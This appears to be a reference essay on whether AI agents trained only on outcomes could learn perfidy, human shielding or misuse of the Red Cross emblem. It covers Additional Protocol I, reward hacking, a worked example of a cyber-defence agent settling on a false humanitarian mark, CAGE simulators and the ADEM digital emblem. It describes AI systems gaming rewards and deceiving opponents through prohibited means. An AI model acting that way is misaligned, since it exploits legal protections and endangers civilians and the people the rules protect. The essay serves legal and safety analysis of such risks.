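# Whether weapons trained to win could learn perfidy, human shielding and other effective but prohibited means

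## The rule against perfidy and how agents learn from results

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. Most of its rules limit whom a fighter may attack, which weapons may be used and how much harm bystanders may suffer. A smaller group deals with deception and cover. These rules prohibit perfidy, such as pretending to surrender and then opening fire, or posing as a casualty in order to kill. They also prohibit human shielding, such as keeping civilians around a gun position to protect it. These tactics tempt people because they work. An agent trained only on results, with points for winning and none for how it wins, has no built-in reason to avoid them. The questions are whether such an agent could arrive at perfidy without anyone having asked for it, and whether the same kind of training could teach it to abstain. No fielded weapon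 is known to have learned perfidy, so the evidence has to come from legal scenarios, simulations and software in other fields.

In the oldest example of perfidy, a soldier raises his hands, and the enemy soldiers stop shooting because the law forbids them to attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. He then picks up a rifle and kills one of them. Against an enemy who shoots everybody, raising his hands would only have made him an easier target. The trick works because the other side obeys the law, and it works better the more reliably they obey. The rule against perfidy forbids him to exploit the protection that the law gives to people who surrender.

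### What Article 37 prohibits

The standard statement of the rule against perfidy is Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary "by resort to perfidy" and defines perfidy as acts that invite an adversary's confidence that he is entitled to legal protection, or obliged to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". An act must meet every part of this definition to count as perfidy.

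There has to be an invitation, some act that leads the adversary towards a belief. The belief has to concern protection under the law of armed conflict, and it can run in either direction. An officer who walks out to negotiate under a false flag of truce believes that he himself is safe; a gunner who spares a man with raised hands believes that he owes the man safety. The deceiver must also intend the betrayal. A soldier who surrenders sincerely, then panics and grabs a weapon, loses his protection, but he did not invite confidence in order to betray it. (Whether the intent has to be a human's is a question that the case of the robot convoy takes up.)

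Finally, the deception must harm someone. Geoffrey Corn, in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023), calls this the "result nature" of perfidy and thinks it weakens the rule, since a feigned surrender that hurts nobody falls outside it. He wants the law to treat an attempt as a violation too. According to *Law-of-War Perfidy*, an article in the *Military Law Review*, people had understood perfidy as betrayal of trust in general until the treaty-writers of the twentieth century gave the word a much narrower technical meaning.

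Article 37 lists four examples:

- feigning an intent to negotiate under a flag of truce, or feigning surrender;
- feigning incapacity through wounds or sickness;
- feigning civilian, non-combatant status;
- feigning protected status with the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the conflict.

The red cross is missing from that list because Article 38 covers it separately and prohibits improper use of the emblem whether or not anyone is hurt. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) nevertheless includes misuse of its emblem among its examples of perfidy. Article 44 makes an exception for fighters who cannot always distinguish themselves from civilians. A fighter in that position does not commit perfidy by lacking a uniform if he carries his arms openly during the engagement and while visible to the enemy as he deploys for it.

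Article 37(2) permits ruses of war, which mislead an adversary or induce him to act recklessly without breaking any rule or inviting his confidence in legal protection. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Some deception is unlawful for reasons other than perfidy, such as attacking in the enemy's uniform, which Article 39 prohibits.

The difference between a ruse and perfidy lies in why the enemy does not fire first. A soldier hiding under a camouflage net and a soldier pretending to be wounded may lie still in the same position for the same length of time and shoot at the same moment. The enemy does not fire at the first because he does not see him, and does not fire at the second because the law protects the wounded. A score that records only who won the exchange does not distinguish between the two.

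The law draws the line there for a practical reason. Deception as such does not violate the law of armed conflict, but a signal of protection is useful only while people believe it. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, argues that if fighters cannot trust signals of surrender or medical protection, those signals no longer restrain them and the protection collapses. The next soldier who surrenders sincerely is then in greater danger. So are civilians, since, as Corn argues, fighters who fail to distinguish themselves from civilians make it more likely that an enemy will mistake civilians for combatants and attack them.

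White, Kwik and Velenczei also describe what they call a compliance paradox. The more faithfully a military builds its automated systems to recognise and respect protected status, the more it exposes them to an enemy who can fake that status. Without a prohibition on such deception, they argue, states would have a strong incentive to make their machines ignore signals of protected status. The worry is old, but automation makes it more acute because an opponent can map and probe the behaviour of a system that applies a rule consistently, and a deception that works once can then be used against a whole fleet.

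### Which harms count, and for whom

Not every state accepts the rule in this form. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and its military manual prohibits using perfidy "to kill or wound the enemy", with no mention of capture. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a page from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber-defence centre in Tallinn, contrasts this wording with the ICRC's study of customary law, which also includes capture. Customary law is unwritten and binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, Rule 65 of the study covers killing, injury and capture, both in wars between states and in civil wars. Israel, which is also outside the Protocol, also disputes which harms the rule covers, according to the Lieber Institute article. The war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court covers treacherous killing or wounding.

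Everyone agrees that the rule prohibits killing or wounding by perfidy, but they disagree about capture. The difference could matter for an armed robot. If it feigned incapacity to take a soldier prisoner, a state bound by the Protocol would be in breach, while the United States could answer that no rule binding on it covered the act.

An analysis published by Just Security, an American online forum on law and national security, cites a leading commentary for the view that Article 37 does not prohibit destroying property by perfidious deception. On that reading, a drone could fake protected status to destroy an empty, uncrewed vehicle without violating Article 37, even though this would damage trust in the signal as much as using the same deception against people. The deception might still break another rule, such as the one on emblems.

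### A disputed aircraft

A recent human case shows how much the rule against perfidy depends on intent. On 2 September 2025 the United States attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs, and killed eleven people. In January 2026 Savage, Schmitt and colleagues reported in the New York Times article *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that the attacking aircraft had a civilian paint scheme and carried its munitions inside the fuselage. Multiple officials confirmed the paint scheme to the Washington Post, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026). One official told the Post that the paint predated the operation. The Pentagon told the Times that its aircraft are reviewed for compliance with the law of armed conflict.

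Steven Lepper, a retired major general and former senior air force lawyer, made the case for calling it perfidy. He told the Times that if the disguised aircraft came close enough for the crew to see it, and tricked them into not fleeing or surrendering, that was a war crime under the rules of armed conflict. The aircraft's transponder was broadcasting a military identity, but several experts thought this made no difference because the people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive the signal. Todd Huntley, a former navy lawyer, considered it lawful to arm such a plane for self-defence, but distinguished this from using it to attack while relying on its civilian appearance.

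*Perfidious planes?* (2026), an essay on Duke University's Lawfire blog, takes the opposite view. It argues that a civilian paint scheme proves nothing about a specific intent to betray, and that a crew planning to pass as civilian would be unlikely to broadcast a military tail number. It adds that an earlier Times article quoted a source who said the people on the boat turned around after spotting a military aircraft, which suggests they did not think it was harmless. An analysis in Just Security is far more critical of the strike but also finds no perfidy. It holds that no armed conflict existed, so the rule on perfidy did not apply, but that the strike was still unlawful under the ordinary protection of life. Even if there had been a conflict, it sees no perfidy, because American forces could sink such boats at will and had little to gain from a disguise. In that case, though, it thinks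 an attack from an unmarked aircraft might have broken a separate rule that only military aircraft may carry out attacks.

On the published facts, the argument against a finding of perfidy looks stronger, mainly because nobody has explained what the disguise was for. But this is an outside judgment about motive, and the aircraft is still classified. No official finding is expected either, because the Pentagon inspector general's review covers targeting procedure but not legality, as Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) reported.

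Corn, quoted in Salon's *The US used a disguised plane in the first drug boat strike* (2026), asked whether there was a credible reason for using an unmarked aircraft other than exploiting its apparent civilian status. This test does not require guessing at states of mind, so it can also be applied to a machine with no motive to examine. One can ask whether a manoeuvre would still give an advantage if the opponent attached no legal meaning to it.

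### How an agent learns from results

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In a simulated duel between two uncrewed vehicles, for example, one vehicle is the learning agent. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, which covers positions, remaining ammunition and whether the other vehicle is firing. It then selects an *action* from its action space, the set of things it can do, such as advancing, halting, turning the turret, firing or sending a radio signal. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a *reward*. An *episode* is one duel from start to finish.

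The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy π to raise the expected total reward over an episode,

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards at each step and E denotes the average over many duels. In purely outcome-based training every reward is zero except the last, which might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. J(π) is then simply the agent's chance of winning.

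At the start the policy is close to random and the agent loses most of its duels. It keeps trying actions that its current policy does not favour, which is called *exploration*. When an episode ends well, the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded the win a little more probable, whether or not they helped. Over many thousands of episodes the effects on useless actions cancel out, because those actions turn up in defeats as often as in victories. People choose the observations, the action space, the reward and the opponent, but they do not write the policy, and the policy need not contain a reason why an action works. If halting with the turret turned away makes the other vehicle cease fire, the agent can come to rely on that without any representation of surrender.

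Engineers have long known that this process finds ways to score well on the stated objective that the designers did not want, which is called specification gaming. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives a hypothetical military example under the closely related term reward hacking. A system is given the task of reducing the enemy's presence, and its score measures this by the amount of gunfire its sensors detect. It begins to attack every source of loud noise, including construction sites and celebratory fireworks, which lowers the amount of gunfire it registers but leaves the enemy untouched.

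Learned perfidy would be a less familiar kind of specification gaming. In the gunfire example, the measurement is wrong, and a better measure of enemy strength would fix the problem. But an agent that disables an opposing vehicle by feigning surrender has achieved the result its designers wanted. The fault lies entirely in the means, so no better measure of victory would reveal it. A *learned violation* is a prohibited act that a trained agent arrives at in this way, without any human having instructed or intended it.

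### Four conditions for discovery

When should one expect a learned violation? The following test is this reference's own, a checklist for comparing cases with no standing in law or in machine learning. An agent that trains on results can discover a prohibited tactic if:

1. the act is possible;
2. the opponent in training holds back because of it;
3. the score rises;
4. nothing in the score counts against it.

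An agent can learn a prohibited act only if its action space contains the act, or smaller actions that combine to produce it, and the simulator represents the act's effects. A vehicle with no lamp, flag or radio has few ways to signal surrender, and no agent can learn human shielding in a simulated city without civilians. Designers may misjudge whether these conditions are met because they think of the actions they listed and overlook the combinations.

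These tactics differ from ordinary cunning because they depend on the opponent's restraint. An agent learns that stopping its vehicle is useful if the simulated enemy obeys the law and ceases fire, but learns that stopping is fatal if the enemy has no rule about surrender and keeps firing. The compliance paradox therefore also arises in training, since a more lawful practice opponent gives the agent more to exploit. The words "because of it" matter too, since a halt might help merely because a stationary gun shoots more accurately. Researchers can test for this by substituting an opponent that ignores the signal, which turns Corn's question about the aircraft into an experiment. If the advantage disappears, it came from the opponent's restraint.

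An opponent's restraint reinforces feigned surrender only if it increases the agent's reward. The opponent might hold its fire for a full minute, but an agent scored on reaching a bridge in time loses that minute too. The tactic has to earn more reward than the agent's alternatives. As for the last condition, a large enough penalty would remove the gain, provided the simulator can recognise feigned surrender.

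Some made-up numbers show how the conditions interact. Suppose that fighting openly wins half of all duels. A feigned surrender wins 90 per cent of them when the opponent holds fire, but only 20 per cent when it does not, since the agent is then standing still in the open. If the opponent holds fire with probability h, the feint wins with probability

0.9h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.2 + 0.7h.

This exceeds one half when h is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent, so a practice opponent that respects a surrender only half the time is enough to make the feint the better choice. Against an opponent that always respects it, the feint gains 0.4 over open fighting and would remain the better choice even with a deduction of 0.3 for each use. The fourth condition is therefore too generous to designers, because a penalty can exist and still be too small to make open fighting the better choice.

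An agent can discover the tactic when all four conditions are met, but it may never do so. It has to try the tactic while exploring before the reward can reinforce it. If a feint requires one particular action out of five at each of ten successive steps, an agent acting at random will perform it about once in ten million attempts. The same agent will almost immediately perform a feint that only requires changing one radio code. Other things being equal, agents are therefore more likely to discover false digital signals than an elaborate pantomime of surrender. Real training is rarely purely random, though, and partial successes can lead an agent through a long sequence.

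Experiments can show whether an agent can find such a tactic through training. Whether the act would be unlawful if nobody intended it is a separate question. The Lieber Institute article limits its definition to deliberate conduct by designers or operators and leaves aside tactics that a learning system discovers for itself, though it warns that a state might present a designed deception as an accident of learning. Answering both questions would still leave open whether training can teach the prohibition. This is difficult because a lawful ruse and a perfidious one can look the same from outside, as with the two motionless soldiers, and a reward can discourage perfidy without also discouraging lawful ruses only if the simulator can distinguish them.

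## A cyber-defence agent that could mark its network as the Red Cross

Changing a few lines of text can make a computer network pass for somebody else's, so false signals of protection should be among the easiest prohibited tactics for a learning agent to find. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law who also co-wrote the Lieber Institute article on AI and perfidy, and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, describe how this might happen in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Articles of War, 2025; IHL is international humanitarian law). They argue that an autonomous cyber-defence agent, a program that detects attacks on a network and decides by itself how to respond, might defend a military network by making it look like one that belongs to the International Committee of the Red Cross, without its operators knowing. They knew of nobody who had objected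 to such agents, which seem harmless because they only protect. Kwik and Wiese present this as a scenario and report no experiment or incident.

The agent's goal is to minimise successful attacks, and it is free to choose how. It might learn from past records that attackers target ICRC systems less often than others, or from the many web pages that explain how the ICRC's status protects it. Such agents can also commonly deploy decoys, fake systems that mislead an attacker about what is on the network. Kwik and Wiese conclude that the agent will present its own machines as the ICRC's if doing so would reduce attacks from an opponent who obeys the law.

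The step about past records is the weakest. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that a cyberattack in 2022 hit ICRC servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people, and that a breach at the UN's World Food Programme in May 2026 exposed data on 600,000 households in Gaza. Stéphane Duguin, who runs the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, told Swissinfo that humanitarian organisations are "easy targets" for criminals and hostile states. An agent that learned from records like these might conclude that a humanitarian identity attracts attackers. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC is more hopeful. He points out that some people in 1864 may have feared that the new red cross would draw fire on ambulances, but it protected them. Both could be right, because general records mix criminals, who have no reason to care about the emblem, with armed forces that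 do. For a wartime agent, the relevant evidence is how its own opponent behaves.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent defends a network against rounds of 100 probes, each an attempt to find a way in. It can leave the network plain, deploy ordinary decoys or display a humanitarian mark. In each round, 10 probes succeed when the agent leaves the network plain and 6 succeed when it uses decoys. The mark makes attackers abandon 80 probes, and the remaining 20 succeed at the usual rate of one in ten, so 2 get through.

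| Defence | Intrusions if attackers respect the mark | Intrusions if attackers ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary decoys | 6 | 6 |
| Humanitarian mark | 2 | 10 |

The agent loses one point for every intrusion. It keeps an estimate of each defence's value, starting at zero, and always uses the defence with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. After each round, it moves the estimate for the defence it used halfway towards the score it received.

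Since every score is negative, the agent tries all three defences in its first three rounds. Its estimates are then −5 for the plain network, −3 for the decoys and −1 for the mark. It uses the mark again in the fourth round and scores −2, which lowers the estimate to −1.5. Further rounds lower it to −1.75, then −1.875, and closer and closer to −2. It never falls as low as −3, so the agent never goes back to decoys. Real scores would vary from round to round, and the agent would need many more of them.

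Suppose instead that the attackers ignore the mark. All 100 probes go ahead, 10 succeed, and the mark works no better than doing nothing. The same agent briefly tries the other two options again, then settles on decoys. If a share *a* of the attackers give up when they see the mark, 10(1 − *a*) probes succeed. This is fewer than the 6 that succeed with decoys when *a* is above 40 per cent.

### What the training environments allow

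Researchers train cyber-defence agents in simulators, because nobody can let one practise on live intrusions in a working network. The most widely used are the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions built on a simulator called CybORG. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe the second challenge, in which a defender protects the network that supports a factory. The defender has 145 actions. It can do nothing or scan the whole network, and it can aim any of eleven further actions at one of 13 machines. Three of the eleven inspect a machine, remove an intruder or restore the machine to a clean state. The other eight deploy decoys:

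- Apache and Tomcat, which are web servers;
- Haraka, a mail server;
- Femitter and Vsftpd, which are file servers;
- SSHD, a remote login service;
- Smss and Svchost, which are Windows system processes.

(Some accounts give seven. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) leaves out Vsftpd, perhaps because of a bug that *CybORG++* (2024) describes, in which the simulator identified the Vsftpd decoy as the Apache one.)

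None of the eight decoys could imitate a protected body. Each imitates a kind of software, and a field hospital and an artillery unit might run the same web server. The published description gives no machine an owner or a legal status, so combining decoys could not create a humanitarian identity either. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), for example, still uses this set of decoys.

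Later environments give the agent less choice. In the fourth CAGE Challenge, the agent chooses which machine gets a decoy and the simulator picks a suitable fake process, according to CAGE Challenge's *DeployDecoy*. In Cyberwheel, the simulator in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), the defender can deploy a decoy, remove one or do nothing, and the attacker cannot tell decoys from ordinary machines.

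Even if the agent could display a humanitarian mark, the simulated attackers would not respond to it. The second challenge has three attackers, which all follow fixed rules. One heads for the factory's operational server by the shortest route, one takes over every machine in a section of the network before moving to the next, and one does nothing. Ordinary decoys work against them only because the simulator makes any break-in through a decoy fail.

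The fourth challenge comes closer to what the scenario needs. According to the CAGE Challenge documentation, attackers can check whether a machine is a decoy and can use an action called Withdraw to remove their presence from a machine. A programmer could presumably combine these to build an attacker that leaves when it finds a red cross. But Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, list the probabilities the standard attacker uses to choose its actions, and the probability of Withdraw is zero. It is also zero for the harsher attacker they built.

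The scoring, on the other hand, would do nothing to discourage the tactic. At each step of the second challenge the defender receives

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i,

where h and s are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers that the attacker fully controls, r is 1 if the defender restored a machine, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. (The −1 is there because the attacker always starts with one machine that the defender cannot win back.) Decoys cost nothing, whatever they imitate. So the fourth condition for discovery holds in this environment, while the act is impossible and no opponent would hold back because of it.

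*Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), a summary by the Asser Institute, the law institute where Kwik works, calls the scenario a logical outcome of how current AI learns. This describes the incentive fairly but overstates how close existing systems are. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Organisations instead use playbooks, which are fixed responses to known signs of attack and do not discover new tactics.

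### Agents without a menu

One objection to the scenario is that an agent in these environments chooses from a fixed list of actions and cannot do anything else. If the designers include a Red Cross decoy, the agent may well prefer it, but it would be odd to call that a discovery, because a human put the prohibited act on the list. The objection seems correct for agents of the CAGE type.

This argument is weaker outside research simulators, where decoy tools offer more options and let users fill in some fields. The security company Fortinet's manual lists decoys that imitate particular Siemens and Rockwell industrial controllers and SAP business software, and a vendor could imitate a hospital's imaging server in much the same way. In the tool described in Dolost's *Decoys Management*, users choose the type of service from a short list (Apache, MySQL or SSH) but type in the machine's name.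 An agent filling in that field could choose a name that suggests the ICRC.

An agent that writes its own code or text is not limited to a fixed list of actions. It can compose a login message, build a web page or register a domain name, and any of these can carry a false identity that its designers never thought of. Kwik and Wiese's example, a fake website that presumably displays the emblem, needs such an agent.

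Removing the menu makes the act possible, but an agent would hardly ever find it by trial and error alone. An agent that typed four random letters would produce "icrc" about once in 457,000 attempts, and the reward could reinforce it only if an attacker noticed the name and gave up because of it. A language model's training text includes writing about the Red Cross, so the scenario fits an agent built on one far better than it fits the agents that compete in CAGE. The idea would then come from human writing, and the reward would only favour it over other tactics the model produced.

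### Why misusing the emblem needs no victim

If an agent marked a military network as the Red Cross, this would usually not be perfidy, because keeping an attacker out of a network does not kill, injure or capture anybody. The relevant rule is Article 38, which covers the red cross and the other emblems, signs and signals that the Protocol and the Geneva Conventions establish.

Price (2020), in *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, illustrates the difference with a commander who sends a few soldiers out under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. Nobody gets hurt, so he does not violate the rule against perfidy, but he still acts unlawfully because the prohibition on misusing the flag and other recognised emblems is "absolute". The false mark on a network is similar. Kwik and Wiese quote a legal commentary in which Bothe and others likewise conclude that improper use breaches Article 38 whether or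 not the deception succeeds.

Their initial assessment is that it does not matter that the operators neither intended nor foresaw the misuse, although it would matter for perfidy. This conclusion is less secure than the one about harm, because the passage they quote deals with results and does not settle whether somebody must have chosen to use the emblem. The question hardly arose until now because, as they point out, no emblem could appear in the wrong place without some human knowing about it.

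The wording of Article 38 gives them some support. It prohibits "improper use" of the red cross without mentioning a state of mind, but a separate sentence prohibits "deliberately" misusing other recognised emblems, including the flag of truce and the sign for cultural property. Operators whose agent marked a military server as a museum's archive might therefore have a defence that they would lack if it had used the red cross.

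Misusing the mark is itself a violation of Article 38, so it doesn't matter whether the mark fools a human analyst or an automated attack program. Whether this matters for perfidy is contested. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about whether a machine can have the "confidence" that perfidy betrays. Most thought that deceiving a machine could be enough, while Price sides with the minority who did not.

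### Posing as a civilian or as the enemy

The answer changes if the agent poses as a civilian network instead. According to Kwik and Wiese, this seems permissible in pure defence, because the law prohibits feigning civilian status mainly as a way to kill, injure or capture. They compare it to camouflage. On land, Price explains, the law treats camouflage and civilian disguise differently. A soldier may blend into a city wall but may not dress as a civilian and hide in a crowd. A military network cannot blend in without looking civilian, because private companies own more than nine-tenths of the networks and infrastructure.

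A law-abiding attacker must spare ordinary civilian systems as well as the ICRC's, so an agent that poses as a furniture retailer benefits from the same kind of restraint as one that poses as the ICRC. Both disguises can meet all four conditions for discovery, but only the ICRC disguise clearly breaks the law. A designer who wanted to penalise only that disguise would have to build the distinction into the training score.

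Article 39 governs enemy disguises. Kwik and Wiese explain that, on a narrow reading, it prohibits using the enemy's indicators only when this supports an attack, so a defensive agent could freely imitate an enemy network. On a broader reading, it also prohibits using them to protect military operations, as this agent would. The broader reading follows the text of Article 39, so a state that accepted the article without reservation would struggle to defend the narrow one.

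### What counts as an emblem online

All of this assumes that the agent has used an emblem, but the drafters of the rules were thinking of objects such as flags and armbands. A website that displays a red cross is the easy case. Kwik and Wiese say it is disputed whether a domain name, a network gateway, an IP address or metadata can count as an indicator, and the answer may depend on the trick. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 also reserves the words "Red Cross", so a false name might be unlawful even without a picture.

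The treaties already recognise some signs that are not pictures. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) mentions the light and radio signals used by some medical ships and aircraft, which states wrote into Additional Protocol I in 1977. Computer networks have no such provision yet. When the ICRC presented its plans for a digital emblem in July 2026, its director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said that none was yet recognised, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026). An agent that claimed protection only through a machine-readable code might therefore fall outside Article 38 for now, even if attackers understood the claim.

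### Limits on the agent and a signed emblem

Kwik and Wiese propose one remedy for the people who build and use these agents, and another for the organisations that need protection. Developers should add supervised learning, in which humans train the agent on examples they have chosen, and use it to specify which domains, signs and IP addresses the agent must never imitate. The agent would stay free to invent other defences. They admit that this is technically difficult because the agent can observe and do so many things. A list of forbidden identities also has the opposite weakness to a fixed menu. An act missing from a menu is impossible, but an identity missing from a list of prohibitions is allowed, and the designers would have to think of every national Red Cross society, every hospital and every plausible misspelling. (Whether limits of this kind teach the agent the rule is a question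 for the discussion of training below.)

Their other proposal is that protected organisations should adopt a digital mark that is hard to fake. The ICRC has worked on one since 2020 and has settled on a design from the Swiss university ETH Zurich called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM. It is a cryptographic signature that an attacker's software can find and check. The requirements in the original research paper, *ADEM* (2023), include authentication, accountability and covert inspection. Covert inspection means that an attacker can check for the emblem without revealing that he may be about to attack, which is a risk no armed force would take.

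A signature alone is not enough, because anyone can generate as many cryptographic keys and signatures as they like, and a mark that everyone can display soon loses its meaning, as ADEM's designers explained in a post for the ICRC (2021). The signature must be traceable to an authority that the attacker already has reason to trust. According to D'Cunha and Vignati, this will be the competent authority for each user, not a single world body. That authority will decide when and where to display the mark, as with the painted emblem.

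Kwik and Wiese think that agents are extremely unlikely to fake such a certificate, and their argument is convincing about forgery. But military medical services are entitled to the emblem, so a military will hold genuine keys. A defence agent with access to those keys could attach a valid signature to a server that isn't entitled to the emblem, without forging anything.

Crude imitations may also keep some of their value. The emblem only makes visible a protection that the law already grants, so a hospital without a signature is still protected. Duguin warned in the Swissinfo article that the emblem's cost is unknown and that some organisations may be unable to adopt it. As long as many real humanitarian networks carry no signature, a careful attacker who finds an unsigned ICRC page cannot assume that it is fake.

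Misuse of a digital emblem could also be hard to notice, whereas anyone can photograph a red cross painted on an ammunition truck. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which discusses a machine-readable emblem for autonomous warfare, observes that a drone might spare a marked target without its operators finding out. An automated cyberattack could likewise spare a marked network without its operators knowing. If the attacking software checked for the emblem covertly, the defenders would not see the check either, only that their agent had become better at its job.

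ADEM is still a prototype. Its lead designer, Linker (2026), reports in *The Digital Emblem* that the states party to the Geneva Conventions backed further work on it in 2024 and that it had its first test with NATO in a military exercise in 2025. A working group at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, must agree on requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol. The group planned to finish reviewing the requirements in November 2025, but Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, were still circulating them as a draft on 6 July 2026. Three days later the ICRC showed the prototype at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and began a phase of testing that Swissinfo expects to take several years. The project's most recent publicity came on 2 November 2026, when an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, selected it as an outstanding case, according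 to ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

The law would have to change as well. States could amend the annex to Additional Protocol I that defines the existing light and radio signals, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. Gisel told Swissinfo that either step would let the rules on emblems apply fully to the digital version, including states' duty to suppress its use to protect military networks.

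## A robot convoy that passes as medical transport

The Lieber Institute article on AI and perfidy opens with an example of a deadly deception by machines. At dusk, an AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian transponder codes, move as a medical evacuation would, and have digital signatures that match entries in a register of protected units. The system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends leaving it alone. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification and withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy releases loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, which cause casualties among the unprepared defenders. The vehicles had no crew, and their task was to get as deep into contested territory as possible before launching the drones.

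The scenario is hypothetical, but White, Kwik and Velenczei consider it plausible because armed forces increasingly rely on software to classify what their sensors detect. They use the term *AI-to-AI perfidy* when four conditions are met. First, one system simulates a cue of protected status, such as a digital identifier or an electromagnetic signature. Second, the deception targets the way the enemy's AI recognises such cues, whether or not it would also fool a human. Third, it induces the enemy's system to comply with the law, for example by withholding fire or rerouting. Fourth, the deceiving side betrays that compliance and exploits it to harm people. The convoy meets all four conditions, though it would not have met the fourth if the drones had destroyed only uncrewed guns.

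The law has always tied perfidy to intent, so the definition leaves out tactics that a learning system discovers for itself, like the one Kwik and Wiese described in Articles of War. For the convoy, White, Kwik and Velenczei therefore answer the question of whether a machine can be deceived in the legal sense, but leave open whether there can be perfidy if no human intended the betrayal.

### Can a machine be deceived?

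Article 37 covers acts that invite "the confidence of an adversary" and lead him "to believe" something about legal protection. Software that classifies vehicles does not obviously have confidence or beliefs. Bill Boothby, whose *AI Warfare and the Law* (2025) examines the legal requirements for AI weapons and their makers, discusses a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag. An enemy who shows the flag and then attacks has clearly invited confidence, but it is less clear that the weapon has any confidence in the enemy.

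In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), Velenczei used this example to argue that the law probably does not cover such a case. She reads "belief" and "confidence" as subjective mental states that involve trust. She notes that some researchers think learning from recurring patterns comes close to certain aspects of believing, but that even they conclude current systems cannot form beliefs. She concluded that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived under Article 37 is very limited and perhaps non-existent. The problem is smaller if a human operates the weapon remotely, because the deception then works on the operator.

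Kwik (2024) had taken a similar view in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* He preferred the reading in which "adversary" means a human and a machine cannot be fooled because it only executes its programming. He also considered treating an AI system as an extension of its owner's will, so that whoever fools the system fools the owner.

By June 2026 both had co-written a Lieber Institute article that reaches the opposite conclusion. Under its functional test, a target, human or machine, relies on a signal if the signal leads it to act as the legal duty to honour protection requires. A system that classifies a vehicle as protected, and therefore holds back an otherwise lawful attack, has relied on the signal. On this reading, Article 37 already covers a convoy deliberately made to pass as medical transport.

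The argument relies on the rule's purpose, which is to keep signals of protection reliable, and on the compliance paradox, since states would otherwise have good reason to build machines that ignore those signals.

Price made the most developed case against this reading, six years before it appeared. He argues from the text that an adversary is a person or a group of people, since nobody can kill or injure an object. The American law on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". He also doubts that the functional idea makes sense. In his main example, an attacker disguises malicious software as an update from the civilian manufacturer of enemy officials' pacemakers, and some of the officials die after it is installed. Price thinks the pacemakers did not accept the update out of a belief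 that it had civilian status, because their software checked certain conditions, found that they were met and installed it. Programmers could make the software write "accepted due to civilian status" in its log without changing that process.

Price says the strongest argument against his position is that attacks he classes differently can have the same result. Suppose two officials have pacemakers, one that installs updates automatically and one that asks its owner to approve them on a phone. The same malicious update kills both officials, but in his view only the second death involves perfidy. He accepts that this looks arbitrary. He answers that the wrong is the unlawful deception, not the death, because the officials were lawful targets anyway. A military should protect its computers, just as it must protect its passwords, which the law allows an enemy to use.

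The password comparison does not work well for the convoy. A password protects the side that uses it, and an army can change its passwords if they are compromised. A medical signal protects patients on both sides, and they lose that protection if armies stop trusting it. Price recognises this danger, giving the example of stickers that a weapon would interpret as a red cross although humans would see nothing. He concedes that if the law permitted them, armies might avoid weapons that distinguish civilians well or lower the standards those weapons apply. He proposes extending the rule on emblems to images intended to look like an emblem to a machine. This would cover the stickers and perhaps the transponder codes, but not a convoy that only drives like a medical evacuation, because it displays no emblem.

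Price's argument also overlooks the commander on the defending side who configured the weapons to spare vehicles with medical codes, trusting the enemy not to abuse the codes. The law does not require the deceived person to be present at the killing. Price accepts an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* in which a false offer of surrender by email leads a unit into an ambush, and the deception counts as perfidy even if nobody in the unit knew about the email. The commander is further removed, because he extended his trust before this convoy existed. Still, it seems more natural to say that the enemy betrayed his confidence than that it betrayed nobody's.

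The functional reading therefore seems better for a state's obligations under Article 37. The compliance paradox shows only that a prohibition would be desirable, but the treaty's wording allows this reading and its purpose supports it. The reading would be harder to apply in a criminal trial, because the American provision requires the accused to use the belief of one or more persons in killing, injuring or capturing "such person or persons". Read literally, the provision would cover the deception of an operator who saw "medical" on a screen only if that operator was among those killed, injured or captured.

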